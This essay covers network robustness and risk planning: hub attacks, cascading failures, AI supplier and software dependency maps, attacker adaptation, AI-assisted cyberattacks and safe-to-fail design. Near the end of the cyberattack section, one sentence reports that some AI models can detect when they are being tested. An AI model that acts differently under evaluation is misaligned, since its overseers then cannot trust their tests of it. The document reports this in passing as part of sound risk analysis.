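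The researchers then removed nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining ones. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the nodes left path lengths unchanged, because nearly all of those nodes had few links. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the path lengths. In the random network, paths lengthened steadily and by about the same amount with either method, because it had no hubs.

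They repeated the test on a map of the Internet whose 6,209 nodes were domains, or groups of routers and computers under common management. Removing 2.5% of the domains at random, roughly eight times the usual failure rate of Internet routers, had no effect on path lengths. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them.

### When a network falls apart

Larger losses break a network into disconnected pieces. Percolation theory, which also describes how liquid seeps through porous rock, predicts when this happens.

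Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. That node probably has more links than the average node, because well-connected nodes sit at the end of more links. Its expected degree is κ, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. One of its links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1 ways onward. If a random share f of all nodes fails, (1 − f)(κ − 1) of those ways remain on average. While this number is above one, paths keep branching and a large connected group survives. Below one, paths die out and only small fragments are left. The threshold is therefore

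f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

as Albert and Barabási explain in their review *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*. In a random network with a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4, or 20, so κ is 5 and f_c is 0.75. The network breaks up when three quarters of its nodes have failed.

Hubs raise κ because the formula squares their degrees. In a scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, κ grows without limit as the network grows, and f_c approaches 1. But if an attacker removes the hubs first, the threshold is only a few per cent.

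A small invented example shows both effects. Take 9,800 ordinary nodes with two links each and 200 hubs with 102 links each, and connect them at random. The mean degree is again 4, but κ is 53 and f_c is 98%. The table gives the share of the remaining nodes that still belong to one large connected group:

| Nodes removed | Random network | Network with 200 hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Half, at random | 80% | 57% |
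| 90%, at random | Small fragments only | 12% |
| The best-connected 2% | 97% | Small fragments only |

The hub network has the higher threshold, yet it does worse than the random network when half the nodes fail, because many ordinary nodes lose both their links. A high threshold is therefore a poor guide to how well a network copes with moderate losses. After a 90% loss, the hub network is still above its threshold, but only about one in eight remaining nodes belongs to the large group. Once the 200 hubs are gone, the average remaining node can reach only about two others.

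### Does the result apply to real networks?

By 2004, excitement about scale-free networks and their supposed universality "had reached a fever pitch", according to *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”* (2019), a retrospective by critics of the idea. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 network data sets for scale-free structure. They found the strongest level of evidence in only 4% and the weakest in 52%.

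Their finding is evidence against a universal law of networks, but much weaker evidence against the warning about hubs, because the percolation threshold depends on κ, not on whether the degrees follow a power law. The invented network with 200 hubs is not scale-free, but removing the hubs still fragments it.

In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume accept the basic results but find the contrast between failures and attacks less striking than people generally think. Attacks do more damage largely because they remove far more links. In the invented network, removing 2% of the nodes at random destroys about 4% of the links, while removing the 200 hubs destroys 76%.

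A more specific objection is that the Internet, at the level of individual routers, lacks most of the features that scale-free models predict. John Doyle and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology found this when they compared the models with the way engineers build the network, as *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005) reports. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers therefore tend to put routers with many connections at the edge, where they gather traffic from households, and routers with fewer but faster connections in the core. Losing the router with the most links may cut off only one neighbourhood. This does not invalidate the calculation by Albert and colleagues, who used a map of domains rather than routers, but it means that engineers cannot use their result to decide which machines to protect.

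*Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* reports simulated attacks on three domain-level maps of the Internet and on altered versions of them. How far the damage spread depended on degree, but also on features such as how tightly neighbouring nodes clustered and whether the hubs were linked to one another.

A network can also stop working while it stays connected. Albert and Barabási acknowledge that robustness almost always depends partly on what flows through a network, which they leave out. Matisziw, Grubesic and Guo (2012) note in *Robustness Elasticity in Complex Networks* that most analyses make the same simplification. Suppose three data centres each handle 100 requests a second and can handle at most 120. If one fails and its requests are split evenly between the other two, each receives 150 and may crash as well. A map of the cables would not show this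 risk, because the two remaining data centres would still be connected.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this kind of mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They paired each node in one network with a node in a second network, so that if either failed, its partner failed too. They also assumed that a node fails once it is cut off from the large connected group in its own network.

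Suppose both networks are random with a mean degree of 4, and 40% of the power stations fail. Their computers fail with them, which leaves 60% of each network. Some of the remaining stations are now cut off from the main grid, so they and their computers stop, leaving 53%. These losses break up the computer network, and the failures there shut down more stations, leaving 43%. The next stages leave 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses shrink to about 1.4 percentage points a stage when roughly 30% of the nodes are left, so an operator might think the worst was over, but they then grow again until nothing works.

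For two such networks, the threshold is a loss of 39%, compared with 75% for one network alone. The paired networks also collapse abruptly, whereas a single network's large connected group shrinks gradually to nothing as losses rise. In the paired networks, about 31% of the nodes still work when losses are just below the threshold, and none do when losses exceed it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between isolated and interdependent systems.

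Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for a given mean degree, a wider spread of degrees made paired networks more vulnerable to random failure, although it makes a single network less vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and fail when that node is cut off.

These results depend on strict assumptions. Real power stations can often run for a while without their control computers, computers have batteries, and crews make repairs before a cascade ends. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up, covers partial dependence, which makes a large difference. If only half the stations need their computers and half the computers need their stations, losing 40% of the stations leaves about 51% of the stations and 72% of the computers working.

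### Who supplies AI, and to whom

Before applying these ideas to AI, an analyst has to know what a link represents. On a road map, links are alternatives. A town with ten roads is cut off only if all ten close, so extra roads make it safer. In a supply chain, links are often requirements. A program that needs ten other pieces of software, each with a 1% chance of failing, has almost a 10% chance of failing itself, and each added requirement raises that chance. The percolation threshold applies to networks of alternatives, so an analyst cannot simply calculate κ for a map of AI suppliers and use it to determine how much loss the industry would survive.

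Cen, Gailmard and colleagues published the most extensive public map of these suppliers in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026). They searched the web for news about 36 developers of large AI models and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as sales, investments and partnerships, from more than 13,000 documents. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that rarely appeared. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could no longer check.

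The best-connected 10% of companies hold 80% of the ties between companies, and about 86% in computing and hardware. Google has the most ties, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues sorted the organisations into clusters and counted how many neighbours each organisation had in other clusters. In computing and hardware, the chip designer NVIDIA had 165, while its nearest rival, AMD, had 48.

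Some of this concentration comes from the search method, because all 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 that the researchers started from. The evidence that concentration is rising is mixed. The share of ties held by the top 10% has trended upward since late 2023, but so has another measure that Cen and colleagues cite, the number of equally connected companies that would give the same concentration index. A rise in that number normally indicates less concentration.

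The number of ties an organisation has is also a poor measure of how much others depend on it. A small trial and a contract worth billions each count as one relationship, and a relationship that the press mentions in several months counts several times. TSMC, which makes chips for NVIDIA and many others, is not among the 15 best-connected organisations, but it ranks first among suppliers by how far upstream they sit. An analyst who looked only for hubs would miss TSMC, even though its closure could stop most of those hubs from getting new chips.

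The map is most useful for tracing indirect dependence. It shows, for example, that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and that IBM rented models from OpenAI when its clients needed larger ones. An office that bought AI services from both Microsoft and IBM might therefore depend on OpenAI through both contracts.

It cannot show whether the office would stop working if OpenAI did. Cen and colleagues did not simulate the loss of any company, and their data do not record who has spare capacity or how quickly a customer could switch. They infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of companies that bridge its clusters. But 55% of ties cross between clusters, so removing one bridge would leave many others. An investor's bankruptcy would also take much longer to affect a company's customers than its cloud provider's failure would.

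### Flaws that travel through software

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps software dependencies. The map has 13,486 nodes, each a package of free, reusable code for building or running language models, and 28,704 links that show which packages need which others. Because these links are clearly requirements, the map is more useful for studying how a fault might spread.

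The transformers package, widely used for running AI models, is one of the hubs. In 2023 researchers disclosed a flaw in it that could let an attacker run harmful code. Hu and colleagues found that the flaw exposed 16 packages directly and 1,336 in all, about a tenth of those mapped. The openai package, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models, is an even bigger hub. About 2,485 packages depend on it directly or indirectly.

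These figures count every package that a flaw could reach, whether or not it caused harm. As Hu and colleagues point out, a flaw affects a program only if the program uses the faulty part of the code. The figure of 1,336 is therefore an upper limit on the number of affected packages in the map. But the map contains only public packages, and companies' private programs also use them, so the total number of exposed programs could be much higher.

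The software map also does not show what would happen if OpenAI's service went down. The openai package would still install and run, but requests to OpenAI would fail. Some programs use the same package to reach other companies' models, and these would keep working. To predict the effects of an outage, an analyst would need to combine the software map with the company map and find out which programs can switch services.

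### Protecting hubs, adding links or depending less

Protecting hubs means guarding the fewest nodes. In the invented network, guarding 200 nodes out of 10,000 prevents the worst collapse. A team that fixes a flaw in transformers can help more than a thousand other packages, provided their developers install the new version. But everyone still depends on the hub, so a single lapse does as much damage as before. Protective software can even bring a hub down, as CrowdStrike's update did. Planners also have to know which nodes matter, and they may choose the wrong ones if their map starts from famous model developers.

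Adding links reduces the damage when a hub fails. Suppose each ordinary node in the invented network gets one extra link to another ordinary node. This adds 4,900 links, increasing the total by about a quarter. If all 200 hubs then fail, 84% of the remaining nodes stay in one connected group, whereas without the extra links only fragments remain. Hayashi and Uchiyama (2018) propose a more sophisticated version in *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient*. They add loops as a network grows, and reroute traffic after an attack so that the working nodes do not become overloaded.

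For a company that uses AI, an extra link usually means paying for a second supplier, which helps only if that supplier has spare capacity. The two surviving data centres can together handle 240 of the 300 requests if they turn away the other 60, however many contracts the customers have signed. Keeping idle computers to handle those 60 costs money every day. New connections also give malicious software more ways to spread.

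Limiting dependence means ensuring that a node can do its essential work when its suppliers fail. A power station may need manual controls and trained operators, and a computer centre may need batteries and fuel. The benefits office needs to keep its clerks in practice. This is often the most expensive choice in ordinary years, but the office can do it without knowing who supplies its suppliers.

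## Natural hazards and intelligent adversaries

An attacker who targets a network's hubs does far more damage than the random failure of the same number of nodes. Most disaster preparation methods come from work on floods, earthquakes and machine faults, which do not choose their targets. An adversary is a person, group or system that observes defences and chooses its actions in response. Some methods that work for floods fail against adversaries because they rely on assumptions that are nearly true for floods but false for adversaries.

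### What a flood planner can take for granted

The town in the valley estimated its chance of a flood at one in a hundred per year from the river's past levels, which are a fair guide to future ones, at least while the climate and the land upstream change slowly. Building a levee does not bring heavier rain, so the town can treat the hazard as fixed while it compares defences. It can then spend each additional dollar where it reduces expected loss the most.

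Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) relies on all three premises. Engineers developed it for accidents at nuclear reactors. They list the chains of events that could end in harm, estimate the probability of each step, and add up the expected damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security applied PRA to terrorism, often in the form

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

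Threat here is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The word "vulnerability" has other meanings in UN usage and in computer security.

An attacker who chooses targets undermines each premise. Past attacks reflect the defences and plans of their time. A new lock on one door makes a burglar more likely to try another, so an expected loss calculated before the lock was fitted may now be wrong.

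### One attacker and two cities

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) illustrate the problem with an example in which an attacker has the resources for only one attack, on either of two cities. Both sides know that plan A has a 0.3 chance of success and plan B 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can guard one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 in either city. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds.

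If he has to choose on these odds, he picks B. Guarding B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the budget saves an expected 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000). A conventional PRA would end here, with the decision to guard B.

Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether plan B will work. He learns that it will 60% of the time, and carries it out. Otherwise he turns to plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Guarding B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. Although neither city has changed, City A, which had seemed safe, is now the target 40% of the time.

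The attacker's research matters only if it can change which target he attacks. If it moved B's odds to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, he would attack B whatever he learned, and guarding B would still be the right choice.

The table shows the expected deaths in these cases and two others. In the third row, also from Brown and Cox, the attacker can research both plans and prefers A if both would work. The last row adds a case to theirs, in which the attacker does no research but sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

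| What the attacker does | Guard B | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Picks B on the known odds | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| First learns whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| First learns whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Sees the defences and maximises deaths | 300,000 | 120,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect can choose the option whose worst case is less bad. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, which here means splitting the budget. If the attacker turns out to be unable to do any research, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the other option.

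Brown and Cox go too far when they say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. The attacker then has a 28% chance of finding that neither plan will work and giving up, but if he does attack, he is sure to succeed. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% when he does no research, so better-informed attackers may kill more people even if they attack less often.

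### Rankings and records that mislead

Publishing a risk assessment can change the risk. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking might skip the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult, and choose the third. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen, because the attacker read the ranking. Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, might try whichever attack the defender's experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true because the attacker followed it, and Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

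Keeping the ranking secret avoids both effects, but the records behind it can still mislead. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, some attackers are well trained and others are not:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

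B is about twice as easy as A for both groups. A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers mostly chose it, so a defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences make everyone switch to B and each group's success rate there stays the same, the overall share of attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%. The numbers are contrived, and the 91% is based on only 11 attacks. But real records of break-ins rarely show how skilled the intruders were, so a defender could easily make this mistake.

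Success rates also depend on the attackers' patience. Suppose the chance of getting past a guard varies from day to day, evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker knows each day's chance. If he strikes on the first day it is at least 0.5, he waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. If he holds out for 0.9, he waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The guard is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't give "vulnerability" a single value without specifying how long the attacker will wait.

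### Dividing a budget

When there are more than two sites, the best way to spend a budget depends even more on whether the threat is random or strategic. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved both problems and found that planners facing a random threat should concentrate money on the sites where it prevents the most expected damage, while those facing a strategic adversary should spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

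Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the formula for the strategic case. Let bᵢ be the damage that an attack would do at site i without protection, and aᵢ the damage that each unit of spending there prevents. The defender should spend

xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ)/aᵢ

at every site where bᵢ is greater than θ, and nothing elsewhere. The level θ is whatever makes the spending add up to the budget. This brings all the worst sites down to the same level of damage, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

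Suppose three sites could suffer damage of $100 million, $70 million and $40 million. Each $1 million of protection prevents $10 million of damage, and the budget is $6 million. Floods strike the sites with yearly probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%. To protect against floods, the planner spends $4 million at the third site, where floods are most likely, which removes all the damage there, and the other $2 million at the second site. Against an attacker who chooses the site where the most damage is possible, the planner spends $4.5 million at the first site and $1.5 million at the second, which lowers the possible damage at each to θ = $55 million. The third site gets nothing because an attack there could do only $40 million of damage.

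| Rule | Spending at the three sites ($ million) | Expected yearly flood loss | Damage from the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate against chance | 0, 2, 4 | $2.00 million | $100 million |
| Share in proportion to damage | 2.9, 2, 1.1 | $2.57 million | $71 million |
| Level the worst sites | 4.5, 1.5, 0 | $2.85 million | $55 million |

The best plan for floods leaves the attacker's preferred target unprotected. A government that faces both floods and attacks has to compromise. Proportional sharing is one way to do this, though it is not the optimal plan in either model.

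In the strategic model, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. That assumption may fit a terrorist who wants to do as much harm as possible, but a thief might prefer the third site if it holds the cash. A planner therefore has to know what attackers want as well as what the public stands to lose.

### Do attackers really switch?

The clearest evidence that attackers change methods in response to defences comes from airports. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. An earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed detectors in 1973. According to the University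 of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists had replaced hijackings one for one with other attacks that were similarly complex to organise.

The detectors still helped reduce hijackings. *Testing a rational choice model*, a study of hijackings, found that new attempts became less likely when detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works against crime, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. But a count of hijackings cannot show whether the attackers gave up or changed methods. Even if they replaced each hijacking with a kidnapping, they might do less harm, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people.

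The rate of switching is not fixed either, so planners cannot look it up. Clauset (2010) found that the choices of Palestinian armed groups also depended on public support, rivalry between the groups and the countermeasures they expected, and that these relationships often changed over time.

Displacement would make the bank's one-day hold on large transfers less effective than it appears. The hold stopped 120 of 200 voice-cloning frauds, each worth $10,000. If 90 of those 120 criminals then steal the same amount from customers of a bank without a hold, the first bank can still report that it prevented $1.2 million of losses, but losses across the country fall by only $300,000. A regulator would need figures from both banks to measure the overall reduction.

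### The case for probabilities

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the risk formula in 2010, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the estimator knows, whether they concern terrorists, earthquakes or machines. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, had already pointed to more than 30 years of such analysis in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine. Ezell later replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems.

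Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that an analyst has no way to take account of information that only the attackers have. Brown and Cox added that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads a real agency.

An analyst can reach the right answer in the two-city example with ordinary probabilities if she asks what the attacker can find out before she asks what he will do. Let q be the chance that the attacker can find out whether plan B will work. Guarding B then leads to 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths, and splitting the budget leads to 120,000 + 24,000q, so splitting is better whenever q is above 0.625. The example refutes only the shortcut of predicting what the attacker will do without first asking what he can find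 out.

She still needs a value for q, and forecasts of human conflict have a poor record. Ezell cited a US military forecasting project that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the project which found that crude models came close to that target using little more than whether a conflict was already under way, the country's population and whether it had mountains. These models missed every new outbreak and every ending, the events a government most needs to predict.

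Mixed models use probability for matters of chance and treat the attacker's choice as a decision. Gregory Parnell and colleagues published one for bioterrorism in 2010. In it, the defender first invests in protection, the attacker then chooses how to do the most harm, and the defender responds to the attack. The model assigns probabilities to events such as whether the attack works and whether anyone detects it in time, but calculates the attacker's choice from his goals. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, recommends models of this general type, in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence before choosing among them.

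Such a model can fail if it gets the attacker's goals or knowledge wrong. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. This method drops the assumption that each side knows how the other sees the situation, so the analyst has to express her own uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. Doing so is more honest, but it requires even more of the expert judgements that Brown and Cox distrust.

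### Cheaper reconnaissance and endless retries

AI makes it cheaper for attackers to look for weaknesses and keep trying. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that security testers had built to probe their clients' systems, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and attackers could launch more of them. But they exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get. The agency said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

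Old weaknesses can become more dangerous when attacks become cheaper, even if attackers invent no new techniques. Suppose a break-in at a small firm earns a criminal $20,000, and one firm in a hundred has a weakness that lets the criminal in. If it costs $500 to scout a firm and attempt a break-in, the average attempt loses $300. If an AI agent can do it for $5, the average attempt earns $195. The firms' defences are unchanged, but they had been safe partly because a skilled criminal's time was expensive. To make the attacks unprofitable again, firms would have to cut the success rate from 1% to below 0.025%, or make each break-in worth much less. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of weaknesses "tolerated for far too long".

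Repetition helps attackers most when each attempt has an independent chance of working. If each of a hundred different emails has a 1% chance of fooling someone at a company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Repetition doesn't help against a flaw that the company has fixed, because every attempt fails for the same reason. Routine updates therefore remain valuable even against attackers who can keep trying indefinitely.

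The episode also shows how quickly past attack rates can go out of date. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. An insurer who based prices on the summer's claims would have been using the wrong rate by the end of November. The NCSC's finding that the attacks were not novel may go out of date just as quickly. In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

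Defenders can search for weaknesses too. Horne noted that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital may have to turn patients away if its defensive agent disconnects the wrong machine.

In the two-city example, easy reconnaissance makes the attacker more likely to know which plan works, which strengthens the case for splitting the budget. Even a hazard with no human attacker may behave differently when measured, since some AI models can now detect when they are being tested.

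### What still works against an adversary

Planners can prepare for the consequences of an attack without predicting who will attack or where. A hospital that can treat patients for three days without its computers is better prepared for an outage, whether the cause is a flood, a faulty update or a criminal gang. Brown and Cox likewise conclude that the US government should spend less effort guessing where the risk is highest and more on finding out which investments would keep essential services running. For a power grid, the important question is whether losing a substation would black out a region, and engineers can study that without estimating the probability of an attack.

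*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) reports that the average developed economy can generally withstand terrorism with little effect on growth, while developing economies suffer more. National growth figures do not measure the harm to victims.

Stockpiles and drills are also useful against intelligent adversaries, but planners have to assume that adversaries may learn about them and adapt. A poisoner who knows that planners have stocked only one antidote can choose a different poison, so general supplies such as ventilators and protective clothing are harder to get around. If staff rehearse the same script every year, a well-informed adversary will choose an attack they have not rehearsed.

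Good recovery can also discourage attacks, whereas it cannot make floods less likely. If half of a ransom gang's victims restore their files from offline backups and refuse to pay, the average attempt on the small firms brings in $100 instead of $200. Criminals who spent $500 per firm would have had even less reason to attack, but those who spend $5 would still profit.

Speed of recovery can be a misleading measure of resilience to attack. Rebuilding a town quickly after a flood does not make the next flood more likely, but a company that restores its computers while a stolen password still works may have the intruder back the same evening. Its staff also have to find out how the attacker got in and close that route, which can take much longer than restoring the files.

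## Fail-safe and safe-to-fail design

Safe-to-fail design accepts that a system will sometimes fail and prepares for it, as when a hospital plans how to treat patients for three days without computers. The hospital could instead spend the money on making failure less likely, which is one of two things that people mean by "fail-safe".

### A signal that drops to stop

*Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes* (Jones, Holling and Peterman, 1975) describes a fail-safe policy as one that tries to ensure that nothing goes wrong. Designers make the system strong enough to withstand whatever they can foresee, and managers often behave as if the probability of failure were zero. The paper's examples include nuclear power plants and flood-control dams.

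In railway engineering, a fail-safe system is one whose failure ends in a harmless state. For example, engineers weight the arm of a mechanical signal so that it swings to "stop" if the wire controlling it breaks. The failure then delays trains instead of causing a collision. Neely (2026), in *Outages are now a strategy problem*, gives a recent example, a nationwide halt to US flights in November 2026 in which nobody was hurt.

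The railway engineers' method works only if a system has a harmless state to fail into. An aircraft can stay on the ground if something fails before takeoff, but it cannot stop in flight. A water utility cannot safely shut down either, because people need water to drink and to fight fires, and dirty groundwater can seep into pipes that lose pressure.

The designers of a safe-to-fail system expect failures and keep them small and instructive. Jones and colleagues compare this approach with preventing failure by using a system's liability, the probability of a collapse multiplied by its cost. Preventing failure reduces the probability, while safe-to-fail design reduces the cost. A plant with a one in a thousand chance per year of a $1 billion accident has a liability of $1 million a year. A plant with a one in ten chance per year of a $5 million accident has a liability of $500,000 a year,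 although it fails a hundred times as often.

How much disturbance a system can withstand and how far it falls when it collapses may be linked. In the simplest model that Jones and colleagues examine, the disturbance needed to cause a collapse grows with the cube of the distance the system then falls, so a version that withstands eight times the disturbance falls twice as far. Real systems need not follow this formula, but people tend to build more on things that rarely fail.

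### From forests to flood plains

W. C. Clark coined the pair of terms in 1974 at a meeting of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. Jones and colleagues connected the pair to Holling's idea of ecological resilience. They suggested that periodic fires or insect outbreaks might keep an ecosystem flexible, and that some societies had customs with a similar effect. In one New Guinea community, growing herds of pigs damaged gardens and set neighbours quarrelling until the village held a feast and ate the pigs. Jones and colleagues called such events "detectable but controllable" failures. They offered the idea that systems gain from small failures as a hypothesis.

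*From fail-safe to safe-to-fail* (Ahern, 2011) applies the idea to cities. A city that relies on one large storm drain could also use porous paving, planted ditches and trees, so that a blockage in one place floods a street instead of a district. Because new designs may fail, Ahern also recommends trying them as small pilots and monitoring the results. The essay illustrates these strategies with projects from several countries but does not measure whether the cities that used them suffered less damage.

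Dutch engineers have since tested the idea on a large scale. *“Safe-to-Fail” Infrastructure* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) reports that a new project on the river Maas saved the surrounding area from destruction in July 2021, the wettest July on record. The river still left its usual channel, but the project diverted the rising water into a 1,300-acre natural catchment that engineers had prepared for it.

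Someone has to choose which land will flood, and *The Infrastructure Trolley Problem* treats such choices as a dilemma that planners should face openly. A levee lets a council avoid stating its choice. It is also becoming harder to promise that floods will be kept out altogether, because, as Helmrich and Chester point out in *Reconciling complexity and deep uncertainty in infrastructure design for climate adaptation*, the climate is changing on a shorter timescale than the expected lifetime of critical infrastructure.

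### The levee effect

A levee stops small floods, but it may also lead people to build behind it, so that a flood that gets through does more damage. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for this "levee effect" using records of thousands of US levee systems and about 70 years of annual land-use data. It compared urban growth before and after construction, on the protected land and in the surrounding counties. Growth accelerated more behind the levees than in the counties around them.

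The comparison does not prove that levees caused all the extra growth, because towns may build levees where they already expect to expand. In some counties, growth slowed after construction. The comparison also measured built-up land, not flood risk. Still, the overall pattern fits the theory. The pattern also changed over time, and laws and regulations in the United States may have gradually reversed the effect.

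Levees can raise the flood risk for some people even if nothing new is built behind them. UC Davis describes a study of the Sny levee system, on the Mississippi in Illinois, which prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind the levees faced a higher risk of flood damage than they would have with no levees, because a levee failure is so destructive.

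The town in the valley shows how a levee can reduce average losses and still make a disaster worse. Without a levee, the town had a one in a hundred chance each year of a flood that would cost $96 million, so its average loss was $960,000 a year. Suppose a levee cuts the chance to one in five hundred, and the number of houses then grows from 2,000 to 8,000. The average loss falls to $768,000 a year, but a single flood now costs $384 million. With more than 10,000 houses, the average loss would also exceed the original $960,000. The new residents benefit from getting homes they want, but the town needs to plan for a flood four times as expensive.

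A dependable AI service may have the same effect on its customers. The managers of the benefits office, for example, stopped replacing clerks who left because outages had become short.

### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily observe. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to another and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow thought a nuclear plant had both properties. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand.

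Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. He added that safety devices can make such accidents more likely by adding parts that interact.

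Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers replied by studying organisations that had few accidents, although Perrow's theory suggested they would have many. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting whoever knew most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. Crews also reported their own mistakes. A sailor on one carrier received a commendation for admitting to losing a tool on deck, even though the loss forced aircraft to divert to land.

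The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's theory allows for long periods without an accident, and defenders of high-reliability organisations can blame any accident on a lapse from good practice. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the records of US nuclear weapons. He found enough near misses to favour Perrow, although no weapon had gone off by accident.

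The carrier crews' methods will be harder to use with AI, because the crews repeat the same operations many times on equipment they know, while an AI supplier may change a model without telling its customers. But a utility or hospital can loosen the coupling, Perrow's second property, without first deciding who was right. People would then have more time to notice a fault, and fewer services would fail because of it.

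### Ways to keep a failure small

Compartments limit how far a fault can spread. A water utility can divide its network into four zones with separate controllers, so that one bad instruction affects a quarter of its customers. However, a zone with spare water may then be slower to supply one that is running short.

A rate limit restricts how fast a system can do damage. Suppose an AI system adjusts the chlorine in drinking water, normally 0.5 milligrams per litre, and a separate device prevents it from raising the level by more than 0.05 milligrams per litre an hour. A faulty instruction would take 70 hours to raise the chlorine to 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit, and a worker who tests the water once a shift would have several chances to catch the error. The device would also slow a justified increase after contamination, so staff need a way to override it.

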